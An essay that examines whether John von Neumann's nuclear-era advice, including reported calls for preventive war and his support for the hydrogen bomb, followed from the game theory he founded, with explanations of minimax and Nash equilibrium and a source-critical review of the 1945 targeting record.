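# Judging John von Neumann's strategic advice by game theory, and the limits of formal models in policy

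## Von Neumann as adviser and the basic ideas of game theory

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born American mathematician who worked in logic, quantum theory and computing. In 1928 he published the paper that founded game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. He also advised the US armed forces from the late 1930s until his death, and worked on the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile.

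Von Neumann is also remembered for his strategic advice. Blair (1957), in *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary for Life magazine, reported that after the defeat of Germany and Japan von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. According to Blair, he believed that the world had grown too small for nations to run their affairs independently, so world government was inevitable, but that nobody could establish it while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. Blair also reported that in 1950 von Neumann was still asking why the bombing should wait until tomorrow.

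Using von Neumann's advice to judge the game theory he invented confuses three questions: whether the theory produced the advice, whether the advice follows from the theory, and whether the advice was good given what people knew at the time.

Whether game theory produced a decision, whether the decision follows from a reasonable game, and whether it was a good decision given the information within reach are separate questions. Suppose a café owner hears that a rival plans to open across the street, and she cuts her prices the same day. She has never heard of game theory, but her father once lost a shop by waiting. An economist who writes down her profits and the rival's might still find that an early cut is her best move, because it makes opening less attractive. The cut may still have been a mistake if she could have learned, by calling the town hall, that the rival had no permit.

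Letters, minutes and colleagues' memories are evidence of what motivated von Neumann, but the memories conflict. Ulam (1958), a friend for 25 years, recalled in *John von Neumann* that von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War were mostly right. He wrote that von Neumann's fear of an almost immediate calamity after the war proved wrong, "possibly" because of "an over-formalized game theory approach". O'Neill (1990), citing the physicist Herbert York, wrote in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* that von Neumann avoided game concepts in his thinking on international affairs.

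Whether von Neumann's advice follows from game theory depends mostly on logic and on which game one chooses. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, argued that two nuclear powers that care only about themselves must each attack at once. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replied that nobody can derive a case for striking first from the game Field has in mind, and that von Neumann's own beliefs are irrelevant.

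Hindsight is a poor guide to whether von Neumann's advice was good. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* calls ignoring him a good decision, since the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. But a householder who cancels her fire insurance and has no fire may still have taken a foolish risk. The peaceful outcome shows that nuclear war was not certain, but it doesn't show how likely war looked in 1946 or 1950, or how much harm an attack would have done.

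### Preventive war and preemptive strikes

A state starts a preventive war because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. It launches a preemptive strike because it believes the enemy is about to attack. Hitting a man who is drawing back his fist is preemptive, while beating up a boy of fifteen because he will be dangerous at twenty is preventive. Preemption requires a reliable warning about the next hours or days, whereas a state considering preventive war needs a reliable forecast of the coming years.

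Blair described preventive war, and used that term. Many other writers do not. Scientific American has von Neumann recommending a "preemptive strike". American Heritage's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a notice of William Poundstone's book of that name, has "pre-emptive nuclear war", and also places the Life article in 1950, seven years too early. Zagare writes of a preemptive attack throughout. Field treats "preventive war, preemption, or first strike" as a single move. ("First strike" only tells the reader who shoots first, so it fits either case.)

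Field argues for preemption, reasoning that even the weaker side must strike because its adversary will have made the same calculation and will be about to launch. The argument that Blair reported does not depend on an imminent Soviet attack, and its earliest form assumes that the Soviet Union has no atomic weapons. That argument changed after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1950 it was too late for the United States to act before its rival had a bomb, but it could still act before its rival had many.

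### An outline of his life

Most of the dates below come from Ulam and from Bochner (1958), in *John von Neumann*, the memoir of the National Academy of Sciences.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1903 | Birth in Budapest, as the eldest son of a banker |
| 1926 | Doctorate in Budapest, on set theory |
| 1928 | First paper on games, with the minimax theorem |
| 1930 | Move to Princeton; from 1933 a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study |
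| 1940 | Adviser to the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, until 1957 |
| 1941 | Work for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, until 1955 |
| 1943 | Consultant at Los Alamos, the atomic bomb laboratory, until 1955 |
| 1944 | *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern |
| 1950 | Adviser to the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project and the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group |
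| 1951 | Member of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board |
| 1954 | Chairman of the advisory committee on long-range missiles |
| 1955 | Member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme; first signs of cancer |
| 1957 | Death in Washington on 8 February |

Von Neumann worked for the RAND Corporation, a government-sponsored research organisation in California, after the war, though Blair gives no date. Blair's only story about this work concerns computing. The RAND staff wanted a new computer for a hard problem, and von Neumann solved the problem on a notepad before lunch. The missile work was also technical. Blair lists guidance, miniaturisation and heat resistance among the difficulties that von Neumann's study groups took on in 1954. Von Neumann's seat on a weapons committee is therefore not evidence that he used game theory there.

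### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game in the mathematical sense has players, strategies and payoffs. Strategies are the plans the players choose among, and a payoff is a number that ranks or measures how good an outcome is for a player. For example, two friends have agreed to meet at a station with two entrances, and their phones are dead. The friends are the players, "north" and "south" are the strategies, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they miss each other. Unlike in an ordinary decision, neither can work out the best entrance without thinking about what the other will do.

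In a game with several moves, a strategy must be a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation that could arise, including those the player will never reach if he follows the plan. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the conventional interpretation of "strategy" does not match how theorists use it, and that this mismatch often causes confusion. In nuclear policy, a government's most important instruction may be how to respond to an attack that never happens.

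O'Neill requires a game model to include at least a precise statement of the assumptions and a derivation of each side's best strategy. A table of choices is not enough, and neither is putting oneself in the enemy's place, which he observes must be as old as warfare. He finds very few game models in the classic writings on nuclear strategy.

### Expected utility

For some games, ranking the outcomes is enough. Games involving chance also require numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive these numbers, which economists call utilities, from a person's choices among gambles.

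A commuter can take a slow train that always arrives ten minutes late or a bus that arrives either on time or an hour late. We can set the utility of the best outcome, arriving on time, at 1 and that of the worst, arriving an hour late, at 0. If she would not care which she took when the bus had a 90 per cent chance of being on time, then arriving ten minutes late has a utility of 0.9 for her. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. If the bus is actually on time 70 per cent of the time, its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is less than 0.9, so she should take the train. A colleague with no meeting to attend might put the figure at 50 per cent. The train then has a utility of only 0.5 for him, so he should take the bus.

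Both commuters are rational, because the procedure requires only that their choices be consistent, whatever they want. Field adds the condition that players be self-regarding, by which he means that they prefer more material goods to less and life to death. Zagare objects that this excludes altruists and suicide bombers from rational choice. Field holds that game theory is testable only if preferences are limited in this way, and an analyst who can choose the payoffs after the event can indeed make almost any act look rational. But the theory itself does not require this condition. Two rational advisers with the same intelligence reports can assign very different utilities to the deaths of a hundred million strangers. Zagare notes that Eisenhower was as rational as the men who pressed him to attack but saw things differently.

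### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Two people dividing a fixed restaurant bill are playing one, since every dollar that one saves the other pays. Most situations in life are not zero-sum, and neither is a nuclear war that ruins both countries, unless each government counts the other's ruin as a gain of equal size.

In many zero-sum games a predictable player loses. Suppose a child hides a coin in one hand and her brother guesses which. He wins a dollar from her if he is right and pays her a dollar if he is wrong. If she favours her left hand, he will soon notice. She can protect herself with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If she picks the hand by a secret coin toss, her brother breaks even on average whatever he does.

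The minimax theorem extends this kind of protection to every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. In any such game, one player can guarantee winning at least a certain amount on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than that amount, which is called the value of the game. A minimax strategy secures the best result a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does.

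In symbols, let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, with one row for each of his actions and one column for each of his opponent's. Let x be the list of probabilities with which he chooses among the rows, and y the list with which she chooses among the columns. Multiplying each entry of A by the probability of its row and the probability of its column, and adding up, gives his average payoff, xAy. He wants it large and she wants it small. The theorem is:

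max over x of (min over y of xAy) = min over y of (max over x of xAy)

On the left side of the equation, the brother chooses his probabilities first, making his worst case as good as possible, and the sister learns them and replies as harmfully as she can. On the right side, she chooses first and he replies. The left side can never be larger than the right, because a player who replies is at least as well off as one who commits first. Surprisingly, committing first is no disadvantage when the players can use mixed strategies. In the coin game without mixing, the brother can guarantee only −1 if he has to announce his guess first, and the sister concedes +1 if she has to show her hand first. When both mix half and half, both sides of the equation equal 0.

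Earlier mathematicians had developed most of the ideas of game theory. Bochner names Ernst Zermelo, Émile Borel and Hugo Steinhaus as forerunners, and notes that Borel had proposed the theorem for two-person zero-sum games without proving it. In 25 pages, von Neumann set out the whole theory from axioms, proved the theorem, and noted the similarity to problems in economics in a very short footnote.

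The theorem removed the need to guess what the opponent will do. In ordinary decision theory, an analyst assumes some probability that the enemy will attack and then picks the best response. O'Neill points out that the founders of game theory developed minimax strategies precisely to avoid such assumptions. But these strategies are cautious. If a sister always hides the coin in her left hand, a brother who guesses at random only breaks even on average, when he could win every time. Minimax also guarantees only an expected utility, so in a game played once, the actual result may be the worst one in the table.

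### Dominance and Nash equilibrium

A dominant strategy is one that is better than every alternative, whatever the other player does. At a football match, a spectator who cares more about the view than about sitting comfortably does better by standing whether the people in front sit or stand, so she does not need to predict what they will do. But when the whole crowd stands, nobody sees better than before and everybody's legs ache. The prisoner's dilemma, which Field finds in von Neumann's view of the Cold War, has the same structure. It is not in the 1944 book because, as Field says, nobody had formally described it yet.

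Often no strategy is dominant, and then a player needs some idea of what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left risks a crash, so driving on the right is an equilibrium. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium. Nash's definition does not determine which of the two a country will have, so that has to be learned by observation.

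In a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of minimax strategies is always a Nash equilibrium, and each strategy protects its player, on average, against any opponent, even a foolish one. Equilibrium strategies in other games give no comparable protection. For example, a driver who keeps to the right is safe only if the oncoming driver does the same. A policy based on such an equilibrium likewise depends on what the other government does.

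### Three uses of a model

People use models of this kind to predict behaviour, recommend action and organise thought. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, compare a model in economics to an architect's scale model of a town square. The scale model may depict an existing square, propose one the architect wants to build, or test whether certain buildings would fit into the space, and an observer cannot tell from the model alone which of these the architect intended.

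The same holds for a table in which attacking is the dominant strategy for two nuclear powers. Read as a prediction, it means that they will fight, and read as a recommendation, it means that each should attack. Someone using it to organise thought would treat it as a list of what a person must believe for attacking to be the best choice, and could then examine each belief. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, defend a similar use, arguing that economic theory can be valuable for exposing weak arguments as well as for predicting. Rubinstein goes further and regards game theory as an inquiry into the concepts that people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. In a later essay in *Economica*, he calls the models of economic theory fables. In Zagare's more ambitious version, a theorist assumes, for example, that politicians want as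 many votes as possible, works out what they would then do, and checks whether they do it.

Field concludes from the absence of a nuclear war that game theory offers little guidance, either for predicting conflict or for deciding what to do in one. Zagare replies that nobody gives up engineering when a bridge falls down. The absence of war does count against any model that made war certain, but Zagare is right that other models survive. His comparison is a little generous to game theory, though, because engineers find out fairly quickly whether a bridge stands, while game theorists can't rerun the Cold War to test their models.

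A fable is not subject to such tests, but it also contains no forecast, so a government that means to act on it has to get one elsewhere. In the reasoning that Blair reported, the forecast was that a clash with the Soviet Union had to come sooner or later. That forecast does not follow from the minimax theorem or from Nash's definition of equilibrium.

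## The wartime record, 1940 to 1945

Von Neumann worked on explosions for the US military long before he advised anyone about the Soviet Union. Ulam described von Neumann's work from the start of the war as a study of hydrodynamics, the physics of moving fluids, and of shocks. A shock is a thin front at which pressure jumps almost instantly, like the edge of a blast. The equations for shocks rarely have neat solutions, so von Neumann turned to step-by-step arithmetic, and from there to electronic computers.

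Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book on games in 1944, so he had the theory available during these years. A wartime job can fairly be said to have used it if the analysis included an opponent who chooses in response. The Army's work on ballistics and explosives was physics and did not need one, since air resistance slows a shell in the same way whatever the gunner intends.

The Navy's mine problems are harder to classify, because both sides make choices. If one navy can mine either of two channels and the other has time to sweep only one, each gains by being unpredictable, as in the coin game. The same is true of a submarine captain and the aircraft searching for him. But an analyst can also calculate from past records how many mines a sweeper finds in an hour, without considering how the enemy will adapt. Both approaches count as operations research, the use of data and mathematics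 to improve military operations. Other analysts treated some combat problems as games. Von Neumann worked on mines for the Navy and spent part of 1943 in Britain, where he also studied gas dynamics and computation, but his role alone does not show which approach he took.

At Los Alamos, von Neumann's main subject was implosion, another problem with no opponent. In an implosion bomb, high explosive surrounds a ball of plutonium and squeezes it until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even, or the metal escapes on the weak side. Von Neumann worked on the mathematics of explosive lenses, which are blocks of faster and slower explosive that bend many separate shock waves into one shrinking sphere.

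### From ships to cities

Von Neumann's physics may have affected the choice of target before anyone drew up a list of cities. *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* (Malloy, 2007) traces the idea of bombing cities to technical decisions at Los Alamos. In May 1943 the committee of scientific administrators and officers overseeing the bomb project favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific, as the target. A year before von Neumann's book on game theory appeared, the committee was considering how an enemy would respond. It preferred Japan to Germany because German scientists would learn more from the bomb, and it wanted deep water so that the enemy could not easily salvage a dud.

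That same year von Neumann, the physicist Hans Bethe and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, calculated what the bomb would do to ships. They found that the blast of a bomb in the air would be "of negligible usefulness", although its radiation would kill within two-thirds of a mile. An underwater explosion might damage ships up to two miles away, but an underwater bomb was harder to design, and Los Alamos shelved it early in 1944. That left a bomb that a high-flying aircraft would drop and a fuse would set off above the ground. Such a bomb was suited to targets with large areas of light buildings.

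Malloy concludes that the weapon's design had largely determined the choice of cities as targets before officials in Washington discussed it. He admits that the record is fragmentary, and most historians have given more weight to the firebombing of Tokyo and other cities. If Malloy is right, the calculation about ships mattered more than anything von Neumann did on a committee in 1945.

### Why the bombs burst in the air

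An explosion in the air sends out a shock wave in every direction. The wave bounces off the ground, and the reflected wave moves faster than the first because it travels through air that the first has just compressed and heated. Some distance from the point below the bomb, the reflected wave catches up with the first near the ground, and the two merge into a single, almost upright front called a Mach stem. The pressure in this front is higher than in the first wave alone, and the front hits a house from the side in one blow.

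The best height for a bomb to burst depends on how much damage the attacker wants. A bomb that bursts too low wastes energy on the ground and on buildings that a weaker blast would have destroyed, while one that bursts too high is too far away to do enough damage. The area that suffers at least the desired damage is largest at a height in between.

Von Neumann studied these slanting reflections for the Navy in 1943, but William Penney, a British physicist at Los Alamos, wrote the report on the height at which the bomb should explode. *The Height of the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes this report of December 1944, in which Penney assumed a bomb equal to only about 1,000 tons of high explosive and recommended a height of around 500 feet. Penney noted that the best height for wooden houses was twice that for the business districts of Tokyo, provided that the crew could aim to within 500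 yards. He also expected heavy casualties to hinder firefighting, and thought that firemen might be drawn into contaminated areas. His analysis assumes that the firemen always respond to the attack in the same way, whereas in a game-theoretic model they could choose, for example, to stay away once they learned of the danger.

By May 1945 the planners wanted a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, enough to wreck a lightly built house, and a Mach stem 100 feet high. Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) puts the right burst height for the uranium bomb at 1,550 feet if it equalled 5,000 tons of explosive, and at 2,400 feet if it equalled 15,000. Nobody knew how powerful it would be. Bursting 40 per cent too low would reduce the damaged area by a quarter, and so would bursting only 14 per cent too high, so it was safer to err on the low side. This caution looks a little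 like a minimax strategy, since it limits the loss in a bad case. The uncertainty, however, was about the power of the bomb, which no opponent controlled. In August the bombs burst about 600 metres above Hiroshima and 500 above Nagasaki.

### The Target Committee

The Target Committee met at the Pentagon on 27 April 1945, in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May, and at the Pentagon again on 28 May. Malloy lists five members from the Army Air Forces, including Paul Tibbets, who led the unit that would drop the bomb. The other six, including von Neumann and Penney, represented the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

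At the first meeting, according to Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, the committee asked for urban areas of high strategic value, at least three miles across, between Tokyo and Nagasaki, and listed 17 places. Hiroshima stood out as the largest untouched target that was not on the bombers' priority list, while Tokyo was "practically rubble". In MPR News' *Why did the U.S. choose Hiroshima?* (2015), Wellerstein explains that bombing Tokyo Bay, which was also on the list, would have been a demonstration, and that the committee thought it would not show the world how powerful the weapon was.

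Dr Stearns, one of the Air Forces' scientists, brought five targets to the May meetings. He had looked for important targets in large urban areas that a blast could damage effectively and that the Air Forces were unlikely to attack before August.

| City | Grade | Points in the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | Industrial city of a million people; former capital and intellectual centre; industries moving in from bombed cities |
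| Hiroshima | AA | Army depot and port; nearby hills likely to focus the blast; rivers that made it a poor target for firebombs |
| Yokohama | A | Aircraft, machine tools, docks and oil; the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Japan |
| Kokura | A | One of Japan's largest arsenals, with a city around it |
| Niigata | B | Port, machine tools and oil refineries |

Those present recommended the first four, in that order. They wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan, and a first use spectacular enough for the world to recognise the weapon's importance. They thought Kyoto had an advantage because its people were "more highly intelligent" and would better appreciate the bomb. They discussed the emperor's palace, the most famous target but the least useful strategically, and left any proposal to bomb it to the "authorities on military policy". They also agreed that any small military target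 should lie within a larger area open to blast damage, in case the crew missed.

Von Neumann is listed as attending on both days, but the minutes record no opinion of his. According to some accounts of his life, Kyoto was his own first choice. The minutes show only that a group he belonged to put it first, though he may well have agreed.

Most of the other business was operations research that did not involve modelling an opponent's choices. The crew had to see the target, so the planners wanted three alternative cities and a good forecast for at least one. They estimated a 2 per cent chance of waiting more than two weeks. They considered following the bomb with a firebombing raid while the city's fire service was paralysed, but preferred to wait a day to avoid possible radioactive clouds and to photograph the damage from the bomb alone.

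On 28 May the committee settled on Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It decided to ignore the industrial areas, which were small and mostly on the outskirts, and to aim for the centre of the chosen city.

### How Stimson removed Kyoto

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, objected two days later. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, recalled that Stimson told him flatly that he did not want Kyoto bombed, because of its history as a capital and a centre of Japanese culture. On 1 June Stimson told the commander of the Army Air Forces not to let anyone bomb the city without his permission. Groves kept trying, and on 21 July, while Stimson was at the Potsdam conference with President Truman, an aide telegraphed on Groves's behalf to ask that Kyoto, the Secretary's "pet city", be restored as the first-choice target, but Stimson refused.

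Stimson's diary for 24 July also contains a strategic argument. He told Truman that such a "wanton act" might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States rather than the Soviet Union after the war, when Washington would want a friendly Japan in case of Soviet aggression in Manchuria. This reasoning depends on what two other governments would later choose to do. Stimson, a lawyer by training, came closer here to thinking in terms of a game than anyone in the minutes of the May meetings, though he wrote down no payoffs and derived no strategy.

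Nagasaki joined Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata on the final list only at that point. The order of 25 July let commanders in the Pacific choose among the four cities, and Nagasaki was the secondary target for the mission of 9 August.

### The claim that game theory chose the targets

Scientific American says that the committee chose Hiroshima and Nagasaki and that game theory would have been a logical way to do it, though it acknowledges that nobody knows precisely how the decisions were made. It describes two countries trying to anticipate each other's choices, one deciding which cities to attack and the other which to defend. But the committee did not recommend Nagasaki on 11 May or 28 May, although the city was one of the 17 places on the April list.

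Choosing a target against a defender would be a zero-sum game, and a simple version shows what to look for in the minutes. Suppose hitting the first of two cities is worth 3 to the attacker and hitting the second is worth 2. The defender can protect only one, and an attack on a protected city achieves nothing. An attacker who always chooses the more valuable city will find it protected. His minimax strategy is to attack the first city with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. He then averages 1.2 whichever city the defender protects (3/5 × 2 if she protects the first, 2/5 × 3 if she protects the second). He attacks the less valuable city more often because she has more reason to guard the other.

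The minutes contain nothing like this. The committee ranked the cities by what the bomb would achieve in each, and it treated the anti-aircraft guns at Yokohama as a fixed disadvantage, like the water that divides the city. It also asked the Air Forces not to bomb its preferred cities. That would have been risky against an opponent trying to guess the target, since a large city that bombers keep avoiding may attract attention, but the May minutes contain no discussion of whether the Japanese would notice.

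There was good reason to leave the defender out, because the Japanese did not know that the bomb existed and could hardly move their defences to meet it. Their more important decision was whether to surrender afterwards, and a game-theoretic judgement of the targets would have to start with that decision. It would have to specify the options open to Japan's leaders, what they wanted, and what they believed about the number of bombs, the Soviet Union's intentions and the fate of the emperor.

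In an example with invented numbers, Japan's leaders give their best outcome, holding out and winning better terms, a utility of 1. They give holding out and failing a utility of 0, and surrendering at once 0.4. If they put the chance of better terms at 60 per cent, they fight on, because the expected utility of 0.6 is more than 0.4. A bomb that cuts the chance to 30 per cent makes surrender the better choice. So does a promise to keep the emperor, if it raises the value of surrender to 0.7. An analyst would have to compare how far each target, a demonstration, a warning or a change of terms would move the chance of better terms and the value of surrender.

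The committee considered one part of this, the psychological effect. It mainly asked how well the people of Kyoto would understand the bomb, although the leaders who had to decide on surrender were in Tokyo. But its job was to choose where and how to use the weapon, and others were responsible for the wider questions.

Some of those others did consider how Japan might respond. On 29 May General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, suggested using the bomb first on a military target such as a large naval installation. If that did not bring a complete result, he would then name several manufacturing centres and warn the people there to leave. Marshall's proposal was part of a strategy in the technical sense, since it specified what to do if Japan fought on. Over lunch on 31 May the Interim Committee, a group of civilian advisers under Stimson, discussed a demonstration to show the Japanese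 the danger they faced. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the committee agreed on 21 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant with other buildings around it.

Washington also had some evidence of what Japan's leaders wanted. Burr's (2005) document collection, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, includes US summaries of intercepted Japanese diplomatic cables. In July, after new reports of Japanese peace feelers, Stimson proposed that the United States offer to let Japan keep its emperor before it used the bomb. Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, rejected the proposal.

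## The Cold War record, 1945 to 1957

The minutes of the Target Committee show that von Neumann attended but record none of his opinions. His opinions after 1945 are easy to find, but it is harder to tell which of them he gave as advice, and to whom. There is good evidence for what he recommended on weapons, but the evidence that he wanted to attack the Soviet Union comes mostly from one magazine article published after his death.

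A signed letter or report is the best evidence of an adviser's recommendation, because he chose or approved the words at the time. Sworn testimony is also in the adviser's own words, but a witness often describes what he thought years earlier, and he knows his answers may help or hurt somebody. A friend who keeps a diary, as Oskar Morgenstern did, usually writes soon after a conversation but records only what he took from it. The weakest evidence is a recollection printed years later, especially if readers cannot tell whose it is.

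In November 1955, four of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission answered inquiries about a speech by the fifth, Thomas Murray. In *Statement by Commissioners Strauss, Libby, von Neumann and Vance* (1955), they declared that Murray's remarks on secrecy agreed with the Commission's views. Von Neumann's name is on the statement, but any of the four could have drafted it, so it may reveal little about him.

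### The remark in Life

Life published Blair's obituary of von Neumann on 25 February 1957, 17 days after he died. Blair quotes him as saying in 1950: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If the other person proposed five o'clock, von Neumann would ask why not one o'clock. Blair does not name anyone who heard this or explain what the other person had suggested first.

Later writers have often repeated the remark without adding to the evidence for it. Nathanson (2023), in *Three Questions About John von Neumann*, takes it from Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography, which says von Neumann "reportedly" said it. Nathanson's footnote leads back to *Life*, so all three accounts rest on the same unnamed witness.

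Some accounts, including American Heritage's, confuse the year of the remark with the year of the Life article. Von Neumann made the remark in conversation, if he made it at all, and Life printed it after his death, so he could not correct it. If Life had printed it in 1950, his failure to deny it would count as some confirmation, and officials in Washington would have known that a prominent adviser was calling for war in a magazine with millions of readers.

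The wording is a poor guide to what he was recommending. It is a reply to somebody who already wants to bomb, and the difference between one o'clock and five would not matter to an air force. Blair quotes two remarks with a similar form, that with the Russians "it is not a question of whether but when", and that the question about the hydrogen bomb was when to start calculating. It seems that either von Neumann or the people who told Blair these stories liked this kind of joke.

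Blair's summary is more useful than the joke because it gives von Neumann's reasons for attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. According to Blair, von Neumann believed that world government was inevitable, "and the sooner the better", but that Soviet power stood in its way.

These reasons do not fully support the conclusion. Someone could accept that Soviet power was the main obstacle to world government and still expect it to weaken through bad harvests, quarrels among its leaders or revolts in eastern Europe. The remark about "when" strengthens the argument somewhat, since an attack looks less reckless if war is coming anyway. But Blair does not say how many bombs the attack would need, how many people it would kill, or who would govern the Soviet Union afterwards. The reasons also suggest that von Neumann wanted a single world government as well as safety, because a government that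 wished only to survive might settle for two armed camps that left each other alone.

Blair made some factual errors. He gave von Neumann's age at death as 54, but von Neumann was born on 28 December 1903 and was 53 when he died in February 1957. Blair also called him the principal discoverer of implosion, but others had already proposed the idea and von Neumann greatly improved it. An obituary writer in a hurry can make such errors and still be right about a man's politics, and Blair had clearly talked to von Neumann's wife and several colleagues. Von Neumann probably favoured preventive war in the late 1940s, but it is less certain that he used these words.

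It is also unclear who received the advice. Blair writes that von Neumann "urged" the attack but doesn't name any official he urged it on. By 1956 von Neumann had access to powerful people. The Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of the Air Force and most of the senior Air Force generals once gathered in his hospital suite to consult him, but Blair does not report what he told them. Blair's article gives no evidence that von Neumann recommended war in a memorandum to the president rather than just arguing for it in conversation, such as at dinner.

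### A forecast in writing

In November 1951, von Neumann wrote to the financier Lewis Strauss, a founding member and later chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union would probably lead to a "total" armed collision. He concluded that the United States had to arm as fast as possible.

The letter is stronger evidence than the obituary, and it supports Blair on one point, since von Neumann plainly expected a war. It does not establish that he recommended starting one, because a country that expects war can strengthen its defences instead of attacking first. In 1951 he was asking for arms, which a country may want for defence, for deterrence or for an attack of its own.

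### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is the case in which von Neumann's own words and the government's decision are both on record. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei (fission), to set off the fusion of light ones, and can be hundreds of times as powerful. Von Neumann had worked on the idea since at least 1946, when he and the physicist Klaus Fuchs filed a secret patent for a way to compress the fusion fuel. Fuchs was a Soviet spy and passed their work to Moscow.

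After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, American advisers disagreed about whether to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. In October the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against it. Nathanson quotes the members' statement that using the bomb would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians". Von Neumann did not join the committee until 1952, so he took part in the debate from outside it.

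Von Neumann gave his account of the argument at Oppenheimer's security hearing, where he testified for Oppenheimer on 27 April 1954. According to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, held four weeks of closed hearings the next spring, and then revoked it. The Secretary of Energy vacated that decision in 2022. In the abridged text printed in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), von Neumann says that he had been "in favor of a very accelerated program" and that he never doubted the good faith of those who opposed it.

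He remembered two talks with Oppenheimer in December 1949, each of about half an hour, in which each man tried to convert the other. Asked what Oppenheimer had argued, he gave a careful summary, leaving out a few classified points that he thought "not very decisive":

- A crash programme would disrupt work on fission bombs, which the laboratories knew how to improve, for the sake of a doubtful result.
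- The military value of a bomb does not grow in proportion to the size of the explosion.
- The United States had the lead, and the Soviet Union would follow wherever it went.
- American bombs could probably already "saturate" the Soviet Union, meaning that further bombs would add little, while Soviet bombs could not yet do this to the United States. Much larger weapons on both sides would only allow each to saturate the other.
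- The prospect of such weapons offered a second and perhaps last chance to negotiate disarmament.

The third and fourth points depend on how the Soviet Union would respond to an American decision. If it would copy whatever the United States built, the United States should have compared its existing position with one in which both countries had the hydrogen bomb. On Oppenheimer's figures, the United States would have been worse off in the second position, because it would have given up an advantage to gain a weapon it hardly needed. The argument fails if the Soviet Union was going to build the hydrogen bomb anyway, since American restraint would then have left only the Soviet Union with it.

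Von Neumann did not explain his own reasons at the same length. His only comment on the morality of the weapon was that his view was "quite hard boiled". Other people made the case for his side more fully, such as Senator Brien McMahon, who headed the congressional committee on atomic energy. In a 1949 letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, McMahon estimated that it would take about 143 fission bombs to match one hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He expected developing the weapon to cost 200 to 300 million dollars, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime bomb project. He also attacked the belief that Soviet scientists were a decade away from such a weapon, pointing out that American and British intelligence had just been wrong by three years about the first Soviet atomic bomb.

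In his letter, McMahon feared that Western civilisation might crumble, whoever won, if war came after the Soviet Union had accumulated a stockpile. People often argue for preventive war from that fear, but McMahon asked Truman to build the hydrogen bomb and then take a plan for international control to the United Nations. Support for the bomb is therefore weak evidence that someone wanted to use it first, though people often confuse the two positions.

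Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. Von Neumann testified that he heard no discussion after 1950 of whether to build it, and that Oppenheimer was "very constructive" at a technical meeting in Princeton in June 1951. He did not claim to have influenced Truman. The government did what he favoured, and his calculations helped it succeed, but other people made the case to the president.

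Von Neumann also said in his testimony that the probability of war with Russia in the next ten years "was high", while that of war with England was low. The chairman of the board had asked whether, at Los Alamos during the war, he would have treated an approach on behalf of the British differently from one on behalf of the Russians. So the ten years probably began around 1943 and had already passed when he testified. He also recalled a "triangular war", in which two enemies of the United States had conveniently started to fight each other. Evidently he counted the Soviet Union as an enemy while it was still an ally. He does not mention preventive war in the testimony that Polenberg prints.

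### Confirmation by the Senate

The White House announced on 23 October 1954 that von Neumann would join the Atomic Energy Commission. Physics Today's notice of the appointment, *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954), lists the theory of games among the subjects he was known for, along with mathematical physics and fast computing. *Von Neumann's venture into United States politics*, an online exhibit by the Archive of the Present, identifies his defence of Oppenheimer as a possible obstacle. The exhibit wrongly describes Oppenheimer as an opponent of the programme that built the atomic bomb. He directed that work at Los Alamos, and the dispute was over the hydrogen bomb.

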